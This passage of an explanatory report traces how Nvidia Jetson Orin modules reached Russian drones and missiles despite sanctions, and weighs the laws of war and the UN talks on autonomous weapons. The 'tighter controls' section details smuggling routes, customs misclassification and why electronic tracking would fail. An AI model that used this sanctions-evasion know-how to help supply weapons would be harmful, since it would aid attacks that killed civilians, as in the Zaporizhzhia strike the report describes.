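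Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, according to Jackson, and other companies took over the trade. He cites a July 2024 Reuters report based on customs data from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. According to the data, senders in Hong Kong shipped about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods to Russia between August and December 2023. The goods included the Jetson TX2, an older relative of the Orin that Ukraine had already found in Russian drones. The total covers all kinds of Nvidia products, and the data do not show that every shipment was illegal.

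In December 2026 the Finnish public broadcaster Yle reported, based on customs records, that more than 300 companies had sold Russia over €100 million of Nvidia products since February 2022 (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*). The sellers included firms in China, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia, and most appeared in the records only once. Nearly 80 have been on American or European sanctions lists (TechSpot, *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia*, 2026).

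Some of the trade passed through the European Union. Luminor, a company registered in Vantaa, Finland, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Luminor's chief executive now faces charges of violating sanctions. A second Finnish company appears in the documents as a logistics intermediary for a shipment from Türkiye to Mayak. Its owner denies any violation and says customs authorities cleared everything.

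These totals are probably too low. TechSpot also describes an Indian pharmaceutical company that sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers in five months of 2024, 998 of them with Nvidia H100 chips. The servers were worth about $300 million, nearly three times Yle's total for Nvidia products over more than four years. The most likely reason for the gap is that customs records list these machines as Dell servers, not Nvidia products. A Jetson module inside a Leetop minicomputer could be missed in the same way.

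The V2U's supply route is not publicly known. Its Orin module can't be leftover stock from before Nvidia's withdrawal, because Nvidia released the small Orin modules only in 2023. The Russians may have bought complete minicomputers from Leetop or one of its resellers, or bought the modules and boards separately. CSIS and TechSpot describe the part as an Orin developer kit, a starter set for engineers and students. Such a kit normally comes with Nvidia's own carrier board, so if they are right, someone moved the module to Leetop's board. A large order of bare modules from a distributor would be easier for an investigator to trace than kits bought a few at a time from online shops.

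### From the V2U to a cruise missile

Less than three weeks after the V2U disclosure, GUR published *Computer module NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit* (2025) on its War & Sanctions portal. The entry, dated 27 June 2025, records the kit in the MS001, a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 attack drone. The Ukrainian major general Vladyslav Klochkov said the MS001 picked out the most valuable target by itself, but his evidence was mainly a list of its hardware, which has the same weakness as the V2U parts list.

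Nvidia responded in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* that the Orin modules were consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups, and were neither available in Russia nor designed for military use. It promised to cut off any distributor it caught violating US export controls.

On 12 August 2026, GUR's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* reported an Orin module in the S-71M Monochrome, a Russian air-launched cruise missile. GUR was more careful this time, saying only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* says that GUR found some 35 components in the missile that should be export-controlled, but in GUR's own announcement the 35 components come from several weapons, including Geran drones and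 the Kinzhal missile.

In its second reply, Nvidia said that many resellers offered pre-owned Jetsons and that it could not track products after selling them, though it would act against any customer who broke export rules. According to TechSpot, Ukrainian investigators dated the missile's module to March 2025, at most 17 months before GUR's announcement. The module could have been sold second-hand, but a new one diverted by a reseller would fit those dates at least as well. Nvidia did not answer when Yle asked how it keeps its products out of Russia.

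By late November 2026, investigators had found Jetson Orin modules in at least four Russian weapons, which Militarnyi lists as the V2U, the Shahed-136, the S-71M and the Molniya. Nvidia confirmed to *The New York Times* that the modules photographed in recovered Molniyas were Jetson Orins. The nine Nvidia records on GUR's portal, which include older models, also cover Lancet loitering munitions and Zala reconnaissance drones. The Orin has spread from one obscure drone to cheap mass-produced aircraft and a new cruise missile, even though Nvidia left the Russian market more than four years ago.

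### What tighter controls could do

The module's low price and small size favour smugglers. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the price as $249, although the faster versions cost more. At the 900 to 1,500 launches a month that Beskrestnov's estimate implies, the V2U's modules would cost only about $220,000 to $370,000 a month. Each module is about the size of a bank card, and a month's supply would fit in a van. If smuggling tripled the price, each drone would cost about $500 more, which is unlikely to make an army stop using it.

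Vincent doubts that anyone can keep such parts from the Russian armed forces, and the figures for Intel processors support him. Russian customs data showed imports falling by 95% in 2024, according to TechSpot, but one Russian computer maker, Rikor, said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than the year before. The recorded drop may only reflect a change in importers' paperwork.

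Some evidence also suggests that enforcement can disrupt smuggling. RBC-Ukraine cites an investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus into the smuggling of Nvidia's data-centre chips to Russia through China. When the scandal broke, Chinese intermediaries ran short of chips and tried to order from an American company, which refused for fear of prosecution. However, those chips are expensive and have few sellers, unlike the Jetson.

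GUR says Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own, and argues for more pressure on that basis. GUR has an interest in tighter sanctions, but its parts lists support this claim. They also show that Russia can still buy these parts, so it doesn't need to make them. A module from March 2025 in a new missile, for example, is evidence that Russia depends on foreign suppliers and can still get parts from them.

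Checks on distributors look like the most useful remedy. Nvidia cannot follow a module through every resale, but it or its distributor should know who first bought a batch. If Ukraine passed on the serial numbers of recovered modules, Nvidia could look for buyers whose purchases repeatedly turned up in wrecked drones. This would work better against bulk orders than against kits bought from retail shops. Nvidia has promised to cut off offending distributors, but it has not publicly named any it has cut off over these weapons.

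Tracking the modules electronically is less promising. American lawmakers have proposed location checks for data-centre chips, which stay connected to a network. A Jetson is designed to work without a network connection, and a V2U with no modem could not report its position. Nvidia could require each module to register online before its first use, but a reseller in China could register it before shipping it.

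Sanctions on named firms may come too late. Most of the sellers in Yle's records appeared only once, so by the time a government lists such a company, its owners may already be using another. Pressure on Leetop would probably achieve more, because it has a brand and civilian customers to lose. But the MS001 used an Nvidia developer kit, so Russian designers can manage without Leetop's boards.

The Finnish case suggests that Europe could do more within its own borders. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, President Zelenskyy's envoy on sanctions, complained in Bloomberg's *Ukraine Raises Alarm Over Foreign Parts in Russian Drones* (2025) that EU sanctions had weaknesses because each member state enforces them separately. He wanted the EU to tighten export controls on European companies.

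Even a complete cut-off might not stop Russia from using the V2U. Vincent writes that the drone would not work without technology from countries that oppose the invasion. That is true of the present design but may not be true of the next one, because Chinese companies such as Rockchip sell slower processors that can run YOLOv5-type detectors. The developers would need time to rewrite software for a slower processor, and the drone would process fewer frames a second or search each one in less detail.

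## What do the laws of war and the talks on autonomous weapons say about such a drone?

No treaty specifically bans a drone that picks its own targets. The ordinary laws of war apply to the V2U as they do to a rifle or a bomb, and the people who plan and launch an attack must obey them. This is hard when the drone searches for vehicles among civilian traffic. Governments have discussed special rules in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to work on an "instrument" until 2028, without settling whether it will be binding.

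### When a V2U counts as an autonomous weapon

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person launches it or switches it on, the weapon triggers its own strike when its sensors detect something that fits a general description, which the ICRC calls a target profile. The user does not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike.

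Under this definition, whether a V2U with a modem is an autonomous weapon depends on how the crew uses it. It isn't one when a pilot flies it in by hand or uses terminal guidance, because a person chose the target. It is one when the software finds and attacks a truck while an operator watches, even though the operator could have stopped it. A V2U without a modem meets the definition when it searches for a category of object, but not when it flies to the stored coordinates of a fuel depot that an officer picked.

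GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft from the diplomats' expert group in Geneva, uses slightly different wording. It covers a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Read literally, "can" would include a V2U that has a self-targeting mode, even while a pilot is flying it. GUR's data sheet lists automatic targeting only as "possible", but if the sheet is accurate, that would be enough to bring the drone under the definition.

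### What the rules ask of the people who launch it

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains the three rules that matter most here.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. When in doubt, the attacker must treat a person, or an object such as a house or school, as civilian. A V2U crew therefore needs good reason to believe, before launch, that the software can tell military from civilian objects in the area the drone will search. It is illegal to use a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.

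Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. An officer who aims at one known building can estimate who is likely to be near it, but the crew of a self-targeting drone has to make that estimate for every place the drone might strike. Developers could program the drone to abort if its camera detects people close to the target, but the camera cannot see people indoors.

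The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. A crew with no radio link to the drone cannot call off its attack. This alone does not make the drone illegal, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But a gunner knows where the shell is meant to land, and it arrives within a minute or two. A V2U can search for much of an hour, and in that time a bus that was carrying soldiers may pick up schoolchildren instead. The crew therefore has to take its precautions in advance, for example by limiting the search to a short period and a small area without civilians.

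### When a good detector mostly finds civilians

An invented example shows why the search area matters so much. Suppose a drone searches a district with 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. Its detector flags 90% of the military vehicles and, by mistake, 1% of the civilian ones:

correct detections = 0.90 × 10 = 9

wrong detections = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

Of the 19 vehicles the detector flags, 10 are civilian. A drone that dives at one of the 19 at random is slightly more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a military one, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of civilian vehicles. On a road near the front with only 100 civilian vehicles, the same detector would flag 9 military vehicles and 1 civilian one. A crew therefore cannot judge the danger to civilians from the software's test scores without also knowing how much civilian traffic there is.

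The example assumes that military vehicles look different from civilian ones, but in this war soldiers often travel in ordinary cars. Suppose soldiers are using 10 cars that look like 1,000 others. A detector trained to find cars, and that finds 90% of them, will flag 9 with soldiers in them and 900 without. Better training would not help, because the two groups look the same on camera. A pilot watching live video might see soldiers get into a car, though pilots also make mistakes.

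A car carrying soldiers to the front is a lawful target while they are using it, but this does not make other cars lawful targets. Under the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a Russian drone choosing its own target involves a different model, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026, about six drones attacked a petrol station in the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One hit a wall and exploded, killing three people. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) lists them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. Andrew Kramer reported the attack in *The New York Times* that August.

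According to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. Once it got close, it chose the object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. Air-defence commanders first suspected this because wrecked drones had Nvidia modules but no antennas. Investigators then found that the data on a Jetson Orin module were not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images used for navigation and, they said, code that showed which kinds of targets the drone would recognise and attack.

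Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that none of the drones in the group was transmitting radio signals, and that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the July attack. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed such drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres in the city, and that the tests took place in May.

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better than anything published about the V2U. In both cases the drone had a capable computer and no radio link, but in Zaporizhzhia investigators also reported code specifying what the drone should attack. Foreign reporters saw two recovered drones and photographed the Nvidia modules, which the company identified. The evidence for the V2U consists of a parts list, photographs of an empty modem compartment, and a list of object names that may belong to another drone.

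The Zaporizhzhia evidence has gaps. The officials described the code, but the article did not publish it. Meduza points out that the article also does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and that the two drones shown to reporters were others that had failed to explode. The fatal drone never reached the tanks, so its intended target is inferred from the code. The readable code is stronger proof than the Nvidia module, which Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, described to Kramer as "the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI.

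Bondar also said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. This is consistent with her account of V2Us attacking civilians at Velykyi Burluk, because no reliable casualty figures exist for those attacks.

According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, a person selected the petrol station and the drone then failed to get round a nearby building, so the three deaths were not caused by software mistaking people for soldiers. If the attack was illegal, the main reason is probably the choice of target. A city petrol station is a civilian object unless its fuel or its use contributes to military action, and Kramer reports that it is unclear why the Russians picked such targets. The lack of a control link also mattered, because nobody could steer the drone away from the wall or the people near it.

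### Who answers for such a death

A machine cannot commit a crime, so a court would have to consider the responsibility of the people who used it. The obvious suspect in Zaporizhzhia is whoever ordered the attack on the petrol station. Intentionally attacking civilian objects is a war crime, even if the weapon itself selects which part of the station to hit, such as a pump or a tank. In comparable cases, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in 2024 for senior Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. Russia does not recognise the court, which makes a trial unlikely.

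A V2U that searched a whole district and hit a baker's truck would be a harder case. The court's statute generally requires intent or knowledge, so a commander who honestly expected the drone to find army trucks might have committed no crime. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 Galić judgment that recklessness towards civilians could be enough. Under either approach, records of earlier mistakes would matter, because a commander who kept launching the drone after learning that it hit civilian cars could no longer claim to be surprised when it hit another.

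Programmers are further from the decision to attack. Someone who trains a network to find propane tanks knows what it is for, but both military bases and petrol stations have propane tanks. To convict a programmer of assisting a war crime, the court would need evidence that he meant to help. Instructions to train the software on a parcel company's vans, for use against that company, might be such evidence, but an ordinary programming error would not.

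The state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible. Under Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for everything its armed forces do and owes compensation for violations, so Ukraine would not have to prove which officer or engineer was at fault, though getting Russia to pay would be a separate problem.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Any special rules for autonomous weapons would come from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

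The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Their chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to diplomats preparing for the treaty's review conference. The session is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, and calls for human judgement and control. It also covers accountability measures and ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Austria, which wants a treaty on these weapons, complained at the same session that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

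Russia told the meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new limits. It also argued that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Russia could therefore say that a V2U with no modem is under human control because an officer chose the search area and the target categories.

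The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

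Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. He openly favours a treaty, but his account is detailed. The proposal began as a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday night supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and offered an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. Russia still objected, reportedly to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the words Guterres had used. At about 3:30 on Saturday morning, with both phrases removed, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

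The target date of 2028 remained, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) both blame the United States as well as Russia for weakening the text. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also lists Israel among the opponents. American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders a lot of discretion.

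Autonomous weapons resolutions have won broad support in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, but they are not binding. The Assembly adopted one on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to its official record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Another won 163 votes in autumn 2026, apparently at the committee stage, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

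Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Ukraine among the 15 countries that abstained on the 2024 UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained. These NATO members on the alliance's eastern side fear a Russian attack and may not want to give up a weapon that Russia keeps. China abstained too, and in September 2026 it supported further work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons without calling for a treaty.

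### A ban on machines that target people

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding two rules to the experts' draft. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

The first argument for banning machines that target people is that they could attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, which is illegal. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat without that risk. A detector that recognises a soldier by his rifle, as Beskrestnov says Russian systems can, might still flag a wounded man lying beside a rifle. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of such weapons.

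The limit to objects that are military by nature addresses the problem that an object's use can change. A bus that carried troops in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon, but a tank remains a military object. Of the object names that Beskrestnov reported from Russian drones, only "tank" clearly qualifies. "Car", "railway" and "locomotive" do not, and the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia would not either.

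Opponents of new rules can point out that it is already illegal to attack civilians, or to attack without being able to distinguish them from soldiers. Some experts told Kramer that armies should even be required to put AI in their weapons, because a drone that checks its target before striking may be safer than a shell. This argument is plausible when the drone replaces a shell that would have been fired into a town after the target had left, but less persuasive when an army sends the drone to look for targets it could not otherwise have attacked.

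Jamming is the main military argument for autonomy, but a drone that loses its link in the last kilometre needs only terminal guidance, and one sent against a bridge or a depot needs only stored coordinates. An army needs autonomous target selection mainly to hunt moving targets beyond the reach of a reliable link, which is the job GUR describes for the V2U. The ICRC's rules would still allow this if the targets were tanks or rocket launchers, but not if they were soldiers in cars. That is a large restriction, because so much of both armies moves in civilian vehicles.

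Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told *The New York Times* in July 2026 that Ukraine had itself tested a fully autonomous system. Meduza places the tests in Russian-occupied Crimea and says no deaths from them have been reported. But *Line Crossed?* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, relays a *New Scientist* report that an earlier Ukrainian test did kill people. A Ukrainian manufacturer said that about two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with orders to destroy everything they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. If this is true, Ukrainian drones killed people this way well before the Zaporizhzhia strike. Such an order could be lawful only where the crew had good reason to believe there were no civilians, and even then the drones might have attacked a soldier trying to surrender.

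The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed deep concern about the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, according to OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), a machine-written summary that also mentions urgent calls for a ban. The OECD database containing this summary has separate entries for the V2U.

States that want a treaty could write one outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and Løvold argues that they now have to. Russia could not block such a treaty, but it would not have to join, and it stayed out of both earlier bans. ThePrint notes that European states have recently withdrawn from the mine ban because of threats from Russia. Inspectors would also have trouble enforcing a new ban, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval can have the same parts as one that doesn't.
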